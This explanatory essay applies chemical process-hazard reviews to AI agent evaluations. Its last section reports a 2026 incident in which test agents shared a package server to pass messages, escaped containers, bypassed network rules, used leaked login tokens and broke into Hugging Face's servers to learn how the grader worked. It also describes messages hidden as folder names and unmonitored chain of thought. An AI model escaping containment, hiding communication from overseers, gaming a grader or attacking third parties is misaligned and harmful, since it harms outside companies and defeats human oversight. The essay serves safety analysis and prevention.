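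The Process Improvement Institute thinks a simpler omission, neglecting the hazards of non-routine operation, does more harm than all of these. By its estimate, 70 to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, for example while staff are starting a unit, shutting it down or repairing it. The institute told a 2017 conference that most PHAs address less than 10% of the hazards in start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. It found this gap in more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it had audited. In many cases the client had not agreed to pay for that part of the study.

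HAZOP teams miss some hazards because their members lack knowledge that exists elsewhere. The largest body of evidence on this is the CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study of 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of these incidents were fatal, killing 108 people in total.

CSB had information about causes for only 37 of the 167 incidents. Inadequate hazard identification contributed to nine of the 37 and inadequate hazard evaluation to 16, and more than 60% involved at least one of the two. A previously unknown reactive hazard contributed to only one. Across all 167 incidents, the published literature already described the hazard in over 90% of cases. The companies that CSB surveyed generally did not use the databases and software available for looking up such hazards.

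Two of the accidents show the difference between failing to identify a hazard and failing to evaluate it. At BP Amoco Polymers in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, workers dumped molten plastic into a waste tank during an aborted start-up. The outer layer hardened and blocked the vents while the core kept decomposing and giving off gas. Three people died when they tried to open the tank. The company had not known the plastic could react this way.

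Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, knew that hydroxylamine could explode but did not use that knowledge to produce a safe design or adequate instructions for its operators. In 1999, an explosion during its first full-scale batch killed five people, one of them at a neighbouring business. The intended concentration was 50%, but the last recorded concentration in the tank was 86%, at which the solution can decompose explosively.

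These counts cannot show how often HAZOP fails, because they cover only one type of accident, they leave out every plant where nothing happened, and the 37 incidents with known causes may not be typical of the rest. *Ensuring HAZOP Quality* cites a lower share from the Minerals Management Service, then the US offshore regulator, which found that hazard identification contributed to 13% of 1,443 incidents. Teams are especially likely to lack an expert in reactive chemistry, so a higher share among reactive incidents is unsurprising.

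One response is to automate more of the search. Park and colleagues describe a semi-automated system that takes equipment connections from a digital drawing and fills in worksheets before the team meets. It combines HAZOP with a method that starts from component failures, so that each can cover some of the other's gaps. They still think the team needs experience and ingenuity to recognise and weigh risks.

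### Four failures at Texas City

"The HAZOP failed" can mean that nobody did a study, that the team missed the scenario, that the team found it but relied on a weak safeguard, or that nobody carried out the recommendation. A better HAZOP team would directly prevent only the missed scenario. All four failures occurred before the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007).

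Operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into its tall distillation tower for several hours while none flowed out of the bottom. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and liquid rushed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect such releases. The drum's stack was open to the air, and liquid shot out of the top and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited.

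BP and Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had reviewed the unit by HAZOP in 1993, 1998 and 2003. None of the three teams identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid out through the drum and stack. They did not list a blocked outlet as a cause of high pressure, or check whether the drum was large enough for a release of liquid. In February 1994, operators had overfilled another tower in the same unit and vapour had escaped from the same stack, but the 1998 team did not address that incident.

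Teams still make this kind of mistake. In July 2025, AIChE published a list of ten common oversights in PHAs. The first is stopping the analysis at the point where a vessel's pressure gets too high, and the second is overlooking where a relief system discharges.

The 1993 team had considered that the tower might overfill, and it listed the level instruments as a safeguard. A separate review of the relief system concluded that an overfill was not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and alarm. But nobody added the instruments to the refinery's list of critical equipment, and CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident. On the day, the transmitter showed the level falling while the tower filled. The separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty inside to use.

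The reviews had made matters worse here, because once the worksheet listed the instruments as a safeguard, the scenario looked resolved and a later team had less reason to revisit it.

**The refinery had not completed a recommended relief valve review before the explosion.** The 1993 team asked for a review of whether the unit's relief valves were the right size. A contractor examined part of the system but not the pipework from this tower. An engineer who read the results in 1994 wrongly concluded that the contractor had covered everything, and the refinery closed the action on that basis. The 2003 team asked for a relief valve review again, with a target date of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

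Auditors had found in 2001 that 9% of the refinery's PHA recommendations were still open, some of them from 1993. In 2004 they found that 20% of the open items were overdue.

All 15 people who died were in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed close to the unit for the convenience of contractors working next door. Refinery rules required a review for each new building. A team started this review for the first trailer, and the checklist correctly called for an analysis of the location. Nobody on the team knew how to do that analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP then put nine more trailers in the same area without any review.

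The refinery also did not generally assess how budget cuts would affect safety. Between 1998 and 2004, BP halved the training department's budget. CSB recommended that OSHA require companies to assess the safety effects of such changes. According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, this was the only one of 26 recommendations still open.

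Gaps in regulation can also leave a plant without a hazard study. In 1999, a supervisor at Whitehall Leather in Michigan mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the chemical that usually arrived on the night shift and sent the driver to the wrong tank. The sodium hydrosulfide reacted with the chemical already in the tank, producing a toxic gas that killed the driver. The HAZOP guide word "other than" covers this kind of mistake, but neither chemical was on OSHA's list of those that trigger a PHA. More than half of the 167 incidents in CSB's reactive-hazard study involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's process safety rules covered, although some of these incidents happened before the rules existed.

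The same four failures could occur in the agent test environment from the previous section, and each would need its own remedy.

| Failure | Example in an agent evaluation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody did a study | A tester opens a network connection halfway through a series of runs | Pause the runs until someone has reviewed the change |
| The team missed the scenario | Nobody asks whether an agent can upload files to the package mirror | Invite the engineer who maintains the mirror; have a second team repeat the riskiest nodes |
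| The team relied on a weak safeguard | The worksheet lists a monitor that nobody has tried at the planned number of runs | Perform a harmless forbidden action at full load and see whether the monitor stops the run |
| Nobody carried out the recommendation | A staff account still has excessive rights on the day of the first run | Make closed actions a condition of starting, and have someone other than the owner check them |

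Kaszniak (2009) drew on CSB investigations in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* and wrote that misapplied studies leave hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". The distinction is useful because an unappreciated hazard is already on the worksheet. Checking whether the listed safeguards work and whether anyone has completed the actions takes far less imagination than finding a new scenario.

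### Why accident statistics don't settle it

The obvious test of PHA would be whether plants that do it have fewer accidents. In the United States, the natural source of accident data is the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since the late 1990s, the program has required facilities with listed chemicals to report their accidents from the previous five years.

The reports are a poor measure of even the number of accidents. The EPA's data included only 25% of the reactive incidents on CSB's own list for June 1994 to June 1999. The programme covers major harm from selected chemicals, and the EPA chose none of them for their reactivity. Facilities tick boxes to describe what happened and don't have to explain the causes at length. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a report whether the facility's PHA missed the scenario or managers ignored the PHA's recommendation.

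Even complete reports would not isolate the effect of PHA. OSHA introduced it as one of 14 elements of a safety programme, along with training, maintenance and management of change, and the EPA's requirements are similar. If accidents fell afterwards, any of these elements could be responsible. There is also no good comparison group. The EPA exempts processes from some requirements when a facility shows that a reasonable worst case would not cause catastrophic damage, so exempt plants should have fewer disasters whether or not reviews work.

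Serious accidents are also too rare for small effects to show. The reactive incidents CSB counted averaged about eight a year. If they occur independently, chance alone will move the yearly count by about three in either direction. If better reviews prevented a fifth of them, the average would fall from 8 to 6.4. A researcher would need about 22 years of data before the change and 22 years after it for that difference to reach twice its standard error. CSB declined to infer any trend from its own figures because they were only a sample of the incidents.

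### The case for the defence

Defenders of HAZOP reply that its successes are invisible. If a team notices that chemicals could flow back into a cooling line and the company fits a non-return valve, nobody files a report on the explosion this prevented. Accident investigations cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can badly understate what a good team finds, as the arithmetic above shows.

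The reply is correct, but it cannot show that any particular study was worth doing, because a useless review of a plant that was already safe would also be followed by no accidents. An independent engineer could provide better evidence by reviewing a sample of the actions and judging which removed a serious hazard and which the designers would have taken anyway.

The other argument for HAZOP is that operability findings pay for many studies. Correcting a design on paper is much cheaper than rebuilding a plant that doesn't work, which helps to explain why companies use the method where no law requires it. These savings are weaker evidence that HAZOP helps prevent rare disasters, because a team may notice that a pump is too small and still overlook a runaway reaction. An AI laboratory would make similar savings by catching an unsolvable task before the runs begin.

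The Process Improvement Institute makes the strongest claim for HAZOP. It says that when the leader, the team and the documents are all good and the study covers every mode of operation, the accidents that do occur can be found in the HAZOP report. If so, competent teams miss few accident scenarios, and the remaining weakness would be in the safeguards and the follow-up, since these accidents happened after the team had identified them.

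### What to expect of a good study

Judging by the record, we can expect a HAZOP to find most of the serious accidents that begin with a single deviation, in the modes of operation that the team examines. This assumes that the system is well understood, its drawings are accurate, the leader is experienced, and someone in the room knows each part in detail. "Most" probably means well over half, given how the accident-based studies are biased. The institute's 95% is better treated as an upper limit, because it leaves out anything both teams missed. Nobody has measured where the true figure falls between those limits.

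Teams should expect HAZOP to be less reliable at finding maintenance errors, ways people might misread what the system is doing, and weaknesses in management, and less reliable still where they lack specialist knowledge. Much of an agent's test environment, such as its network rules, accounts and storage, is familiar technology with well-documented faults. A new model's abilities are unfamiliar, so the team's position is closer to that of the staff at Augusta, who did not know the hazards of their plastic.

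A team can at least state what it has left out. Taylor argued in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. If a worksheet ends with "we did not examine restarts, or agents that communicate between runs", whoever approves the experiment can act on those gaps.

The scenarios a review misses also limit how much it can reduce risk. If a team finds 90% of equally likely scenarios, even perfect safeguards against those scenarios can reduce the risk by at most 90%. To reduce it further, a laboratory needs protection that works against routes to harm nobody has thought of, such as removing the network connection or keeping anything valuable out of the agent's reach.

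## Hazard reviews of experiments: the T2 and Texas Tech explosions

A HAZOP team looks for ways a process could depart from its design, and at most chemical plants it can draw on years of experience running the same process. Researchers may change an experiment every week, and they run it because they don't know how it will turn out, so the method may not help them. The CSB investigated two explosions that are relevant to this question, one at T2, a small company that had scaled up a laboratory recipe, and one in a laboratory at Texas Tech University.

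### T2 and the reaction above 390°F

T2 Laboratories, in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 employees and made a petrol additive. Neither of its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had worked with reactive processes before. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the chemist developed a recipe from old patents and made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and get the highest yield. The temperature never went above 380°F (193°C), and he saw no extreme heating.

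In the first step of the recipe, molten sodium reacts with another ingredient in a solvent and gives off heat. T2 ran this step at about 350°F. Above 390°F, the sodium also reacts with the solvent, far more violently. All the test batches had stayed at least 10°F below that point.

The glass reactor was also a poor guide to how much cooling the production reactor would need. It needed no cooling and sometimes had to be heated, because a small vessel has a lot of surface per litre and loses heat easily. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one had about 1/21 as much surface per litre (21 is the cube root of 9,300).

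The first production batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly. T2 added cooling to the first step and carried on. The fifth batch had a runaway reaction, and the tenth also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated one to isolate the problem. After the eleventh, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In 2005 T2 made its batches a third larger, and CSB found no record of any further analysis.

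On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem. The reactor burst ten minutes later. The explosion killed four people, including the chemical engineer, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

The reactor had only one cooling supply, and a single fault, such as a stuck valve, a blocked pipe or a wrong temperature reading, could have disabled it. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the cooling system. The last protection was a disk designed to burst at 400 pounds per square inch and release the pressure, but T2 had sized it for normal operation. CSB calculated that no disk set at 400 pounds, however large, was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 pounds probably would have prevented the second reaction, because the liquid would have boiled off early and carried heat away.

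### What a HAZOP could have told T2

One of T2's design consultants had pointed out that the scale-up needed a HAZOP. CSB found no evidence that T2 did one, and OSHA's rule did not require a PHA for this step.

The CSB judged that a comprehensive HAZOP would probably have identified the need to test how much heat the reaction produces and how fast, as well as the limits of the cooling and pressure relief. It did not claim that the team would have discovered the second reaction. The guide words lead a team from "no cooling water" to "higher temperature" even if its members know little chemistry, but somebody then has to say what happens at 400°F. At T2, the correct entry would have been "consequences unknown", with a laboratory test as the action.

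A thorough literature search might have given the team a hint, since a 1960 patent that CSB lists as related to the process suggests that sodium reacts with the solvent slightly above T2's operating temperature. But patents generally don't describe hazards, and CSB found nothing published on the reactive hazards of making this additive.

CSB did the missing test after the accident, using equipment that loses very little heat, so that a small sample behaves more like the contents of a large vessel. The first tests, in small open containers, showed two bursts of heat, but some of the liquid evaporated, so the full runaway did not develop. The investigators then sealed about 50 grams of T2's mixture in a larger test cell, inside a stronger vessel. Above 390°F the temperature rose at up to 2,340°F a minute and the cell burst. The 110 earlier one-litre batches had not revealed this hazard.

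Those 110 batches were evidence only about a one-litre reactor that stayed below 380°F. If each had the same independent chance of a runaway, then 110 batches without one would put that chance below about 2.7%, with 95% confidence. That bound did not apply to production, where one of the first five batches ran away. T2 could not have learned anything about a larger or hotter reactor by running more batches of the same kind.

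A review or small-scale test is not enough if it doesn't check for the main hazard. CSB's report also describes Morton International, a company in New Jersey that assessed a dye process in 1990 and again five years later. Neither assessment considered a runaway reaction, and in 1998 a runaway reaction injured nine employees. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, did test its process on a small scale, but the bench tests were meant to maximise yield and did not reveal a second reaction that gave off a lot of heat. The company then made three batches in a 30-gallon reactor and changed the recipe before moving to a 4,000-gallon reactor. The reaction in the first full batch ran away in April 2004, releasing toxic vapour that sent 154 people to hospital.

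Companies still have this problem. The Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), on a 2024 accident, lists the understanding of reaction hazards first among its safety issues.

### Texas Tech and the 100-milligram limit

The researchers at Texas Tech University knew they were making potentially explosive compounds, which were for a federal programme on detecting explosives. The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the professors told some students about the limit in person and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

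Two graduate students needed enough of a new compound for several tests. They worried that small batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, 100 times the limit. They did not consult the professors, and no written rule required them to. They knew from experience that small amounts of the compound did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that larger amounts would not either.

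On 7 January 2010 the senior student put about half the batch in a mortar, wetted it and broke up the clumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir it once more, and the compound detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

The students had a good scientific reason for the larger batch, since it would make their measurements more consistent. They may have seen it only as an improvement to the experiment, as a tester might when increasing a study from ten runs to 1,000.

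About three years earlier, the same research groups had received two warnings. In one, a reaction began to give off gas with loud bangs, and the student fled. The groups concluded that she should have stayed to inform the emergency services. In the other, a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor found out by asking about the amount at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the groups, and some members did not hear of either incident until after the 2010 explosion.

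CSB found that nobody had formally evaluated the hazards of the work. The university had modelled its safety plan on an OSHA standard that deals mainly with the health effects of chemicals and contains little about explosions. The research contracts required advance approval for experiments on people or animals, but not for making explosives. University safety inspectors could report violations but had no authority to close a laboratory, and some professors thought the inspections interfered with their research.

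This experiment did not need a full HAZOP. The relevant deviation is "more quantity", and a short conversation with either professor would probably have stopped the scale-up. The laboratory had no written limit and no rule about who could approve an exception.

After the accident, a review board for the whole programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams. It followed US Navy guidelines, according to which that amount can injure a person but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. Both limits restrict the damage if the compound explodes, so they don't depend on predicting whether it will. The AI equivalent is to set an agent's access on the assumption that it will take an unsanctioned action.

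The missing review also led to lost research time. Work on energetic materials stopped for about four months at Texas Tech and for up to ten months at its partner universities. By comparison, a small HAZOP takes one to three weeks, according to the earlier estimate.

### Choosing a review that fits the experiment

CSB doubted that universities could use industrial methods unchanged. Its report reproduces a chart in which the Center for Chemical Process Safety recommends what-if analysis for research and development and for pilot plants, which are small trial versions of a production process. The Center recommends HAZOP for pilot plants but not for research and development, which makes sense because a HAZOP needs a settled design to examine. However, CSB describes an academic laboratory whose researchers learned to do HAZOPs themselves.

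CSB asked the American Chemical Society (ACS) to write guidance for laboratories. ACS's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) describes five tools, which researchers can combine. The last column below gives a possible use for each one in an AI laboratory.

| Tool | What researchers do | Where it fits | Possible use in an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control banding | Assign work to one of four hazard levels, each with standard precautions | A general assessment of a laboratory | Set a standard sandbox for each level of access |
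| Job hazard analysis | List the steps of a task, with the hazards and controls for each | Tasks in which one mistake could cause serious harm | Review how staff change network rules during a study |
| What-if analysis | Ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow | Simple experiments, or complex ones divided into parts | Review a new tool or a new kind of task |
| Checklist | Confirm that known precautions are in place | Work that people repeat | Check logging and shutdown before each run |
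| Structured operating procedure | Assess each aspect of the work and write down how to do it safely | Repeated procedures with known hazards | Write instructions for building and deleting containers |

The what-if chapter presents HAZOP as a way to generate more questions. ACS provides a table that combines guide words with parameters. For example, "more" combined with "reaction" means a runaway reaction, and "as well as" combined with "reaction" means an unexpected one. A research team can therefore use the guide words without doing a full HAZOP study.

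ACS also gives advice on handling change, which was a problem at both T2 and Texas Tech. It says that changes such as scaling up, using equipment in a new way or losing an experienced colleague may make an old analysis inadequate. It recommends setting thresholds and making sure everyone knows who can authorise work beyond them. When something unexpected happens, as it did three times in T2's first ten batches, ACS advises researchers to pause and check whether they need a new analysis.

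According to the ACS guidance, what-if analysis works only if someone has the expertise to ask the right questions. People new to hazard evaluation may not recognize the gaps in their knowledge, so ACS recommends that they involve colleagues with different levels of experience and start carefully on a small scale.

Two surveys give some evidence that researchers use formal reviews, but little about whether this guidance had an effect. In an international survey of about 2,400 scientists, reported in Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* (January 2013), almost two-thirds of British respondents said they used their organisation's approved risk-assessment form. Only a quarter of American respondents did, and more than half of the Americans assessed risk "informally". The sample was not random, and the survey came before the ACS guidance. Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues (2022)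 found in *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* that about 70% of academic respondents used a standard safety review for new or modified set-ups. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the higher figure does not show that practice improved.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* rates the ACS response as exceeding the board's recommendation, but the rating applies only to the document. The document's effect on accidents is hard to measure. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* describes underreporting as a significant problem, and *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* reports that there is no authoritative database of laboratory accidents and near misses.

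### Small tests that look for trouble

A review can examine only the hazards that someone on the team can name, even if only as vaguely as "whatever happens at 400°F". To find out what does happen, the team needs to run an experiment, preferably one small enough to fail without hurting anyone. The team should use the review to identify conditions that nobody understands, explore them in a contained test, and review the results before making the experiment larger.

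The chemical cases suggest how to design such tests. T2 needed to test its reaction beyond the normal operating range, behind a strong barrier. MFG needed to look for hazards as well as yield, and to keep the recipe the same as it scaled up.

A laboratory could start an agent evaluation with a few runs in an environment with nothing valuable in it and no connection to real systems. It could then increase the number of runs, their length and the agent's access one at a time. It could also use a weaker model first. At each stage staff would read what the agents tried, since a score, like T2's yield, can look good while a hazard goes unnoticed. A short time limit may mislead staff as the one-litre reactor did, because an agent that runs out of time while still trying legitimate approaches never tries illegitimate ones. At least one early test should therefore give agents a task they cannot solve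 and plenty of time.

A small test can still miss a rare event. If 100 runs produce no escapes, the chance of an escape is probably below about 3% per run, by the same arithmetic as for T2's 110 batches. At 3%, a study of 1,000 runs would still produce about 30 escapes. Some hazards, such as those from agents passing messages to one another, also appear only at scale.

Chemists can partly correct for scale, because they know how heat loss changes with vessel size and can build equipment that imitates a larger vessel. AI researchers have no comparable formula for an agent's behaviour, and an agent may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A clean result at one stage is a reason to try the next, but the safeguards for the next stage should be able to handle worse behaviour than the laboratory has seen so far.

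## OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software and had put the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. But since May, agents had been using a server inside OpenAI to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and some OpenAI staff had noticed.

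In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the test environment, the attack and the warnings that came before it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They mostly studied 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI is the main source for its own decisions.

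### One server behind several barriers

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag from the machine that runs it. The instructions ruled out other methods.

Every run had its own container with no direct connection to the internet, and separate network rules blocked unapproved outbound traffic. Agents could install software from a package server, much like the package mirror in the earlier example. OpenAI ran this server on its own computers using Artifactory, a commercial product. A general security tool monitored the research environment for signs of intrusion.

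In its first statement on the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment highly isolated because the agents' only network access was for installing packages. In HAZOP terms, this limit on access was the design intention.

The package server was the weak point because it combined three properties. Many agents used it, so it could carry messages between them. It had its own internet connection for downloading packages, so it could carry traffic past the network rules. It was also a large piece of software with flaws, so agents trained to attack software could take control of it. A fault in this one server could defeat both the containers and the network rules, even though they look like two barriers on a diagram.

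OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, as a test of this kind requires. It left out other protections that the test could have kept. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. Reading an agent's reasoning does not make the agent worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have measured the same abilities with the monitors running.

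The agents also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its public models. In a test after the incident, adding ChatGPT's instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Such instructions might lower the score slightly, but ExploitGym was not meant to measure the ability to break into another company. A HAZOP team could have listed each missing safeguard and asked whether the experiment needed to run without it.

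### What the design already showed

If a team had reviewed the evaluation before the first run, they could have used "reverse flow of data" to ask whether an agent could send anything to the package server. The agents could do so without exploiting a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them all the same login, which let them write files.

With the guide word "other than", analysts consider what else the server might be used for. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory's makers did not specifically design it to keep users' activity separate. Before any agents tried to communicate, they could see which packages other agents were fetching. The engineer who maintained the server would probably have known this.

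The relevant deviation for the tasks is "no solution". The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible, because it is hard to tell whether a vulnerability is enough for an attack. OpenAI's results also suggested this, since there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, despite many attempts.

Those 198 tasks, which no model had solved, made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700). OpenAI made this comparison only after the attack, but a team could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand.

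The number of impossible tasks may be higher. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If that share applies to the tasks, 269 to 359 of them would be impossible, well above 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models had already obtained at least about 70 flags by some other method. OpenAI's grader would not have detected this, because it checked only the flag, not how the agent got it.

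Removing all 198 tasks would have made the evaluation less informative, because some of them may only be very hard, and a model that solved one would have shown a new and dangerous ability. OpenAI could instead have run them separately, with fewer agents and a way to report that a task seemed impossible. A shorter time limit would also have helped, since agents joined the message board more often when they had more room to reason. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow.

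"More agents" was also a deviation worth recording. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and it took only one to start a message board that the others could find.

### May and June: the deviations happen

By the summer, a team could have predicted most of this from earlier events. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, because it required files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own.

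By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the message board. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

Agents with permitted web access had also begun to use other people's Hugging Face accounts, through login tokens that the owners had accidentally made public. On 13 May an agent used one of these tokens to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents used such tokens to create a repository. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack, but both involved Hugging Face, an agent that needed a file, and somebody else's credentials.

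In a chemical plant, the events in May would be near misses, and OSHA's rule requires a hazard review to consider earlier incidents that could have turned catastrophic. Those events happened during training, whereas ExploitGym was an evaluation, so a team that reviewed only the evaluation might have treated the training runs as someone else's responsibility. The shared server is a good reason to include both in the study.

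Waiting also created a problem that plants do not face, because training rewarded agents that got the right answer through a workaround and made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task had increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication. That model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, so by July OpenAI was testing agents that had practised the deviations a HAZOP would have listed.

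On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym exploited another flaw and gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day the security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

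OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that an alert about hacking seems normal during a hacking test, especially if nobody outside the company has reported any damage. The staff on call would have needed to know which kinds of hacking the test was supposed to include.

A HAZOP could have helped by establishing in advance when to stop the run. If the worksheet had listed "agents exchange messages between runs" and "agent reaches an unlisted machine", each with the action "stop the run", the responders could have followed it without judging the danger themselves. Stopping the evaluation would have interrupted the agents a week before they caused an outage, although it would not have repaired the server.

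### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and it stopped working. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and unauthorised software, and realised that agents had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline and built a new one. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. On 6 July it reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

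According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. One team had seen messages in late May, and the responders on 27 June had described the board, but this information did not reach the people deciding what to repair. They fixed the break-in they knew about, and rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect.

OSHA's rule requires employers to carry out a pre-start-up safety review at a new facility, and at an existing one after a significant modification. Before dangerous material enters the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that the procedures are adequate, that someone has reviewed any changes, and that the operators are trained. The rule does not cover computer systems, but these checks suit the restart well.

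| Question before start-up | The situation on 7 July |
|---|---|
| Does the system match its design? | Agents could still leave messages on the server and reach the internet through it |
| Are the emergency procedures adequate? | Ten days earlier, staff had let a run continue after discovering that agents were communicating |
| Has someone reviewed the change for new and remaining hazards? | The repairs blocked known routes, but many agents still shared one server with an internet connection |
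| Do the people in charge know the hazards? | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board |

Anyone who brought together the people who had handled the earlier events could have learned the last three answers on 7 July. The first would have been harder to learn because, after the rebuild, agents wrote messages as the names of folders, which they could create with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. A tester who tried to upload an ordinary file might have been refused and concluded that agents could no longer write to the server.

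The flaw that gave agents a route to the internet in July was also unknown to OpenAI and JFrog, so no HAZOP team could have named it. But agents had already exploited two other flaws in the same product within about six weeks, so it was reasonable to expect a third. Without looking for a specific flaw, a team could have assumed that an agent would control the package server. Since the diagram shows that the server can reach the internet, the team could have concluded that the agent would be able to reach it too.

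Under that assumption, OpenAI could instead have loaded the necessary packages in advance and disconnected the server, or given each run a separate copy. Some tasks would have failed because a package was missing. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback after the attack, when it removed Artifactory from this environment altogether.

The repairs failed quickly. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 agents had reached a public website. OpenAI could have restarted with a hundred runs and had someone read the logs overnight. This might have revealed the problem, though a smaller group of agents might have needed longer to find the route.

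A review like this would probably have delayed the evaluation by a few days. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### From the package server to Hugging Face

On 8 July an agent spent several hours on a task and concluded that the vulnerability it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It left a request for ideas on the package server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

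About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber filters.

On 9 July, two agents got out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines underneath. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly. The network rules blocked the attempt, as OpenAI had designed them to, but the agent got around them by going through the package server.

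The agents attacked Hugging Face because some of them had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, as well as whether their answers were correct. OpenAI's version did not check which vulnerability they used. The agents could already have submitted correct answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out from public information how the benchmark generates its flags.

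Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had said in its July statement that the agents were looking for test solutions. A grader is supposed to keep the answer secret, so a HAZOP team could have noticed that the method for generating flags was public. The team could hardly have predicted that agents would attack a company to get around a check that did not exist.

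On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July, agents used unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to read secrets and then to run commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. In total, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff could have foreseen that agents told to hack, with their usual filters off, might attack whatever they could reach, though the staff could not have known about flaws in another company's systems.

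The scale of the cooperation was much harder to foresee. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work to others. Agents agreed on ways to pause or veto an action, and some signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Several gathered information for the rest even though doing so ruined their own chances of passing the test. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in, although a few refused because they considered it unethical.

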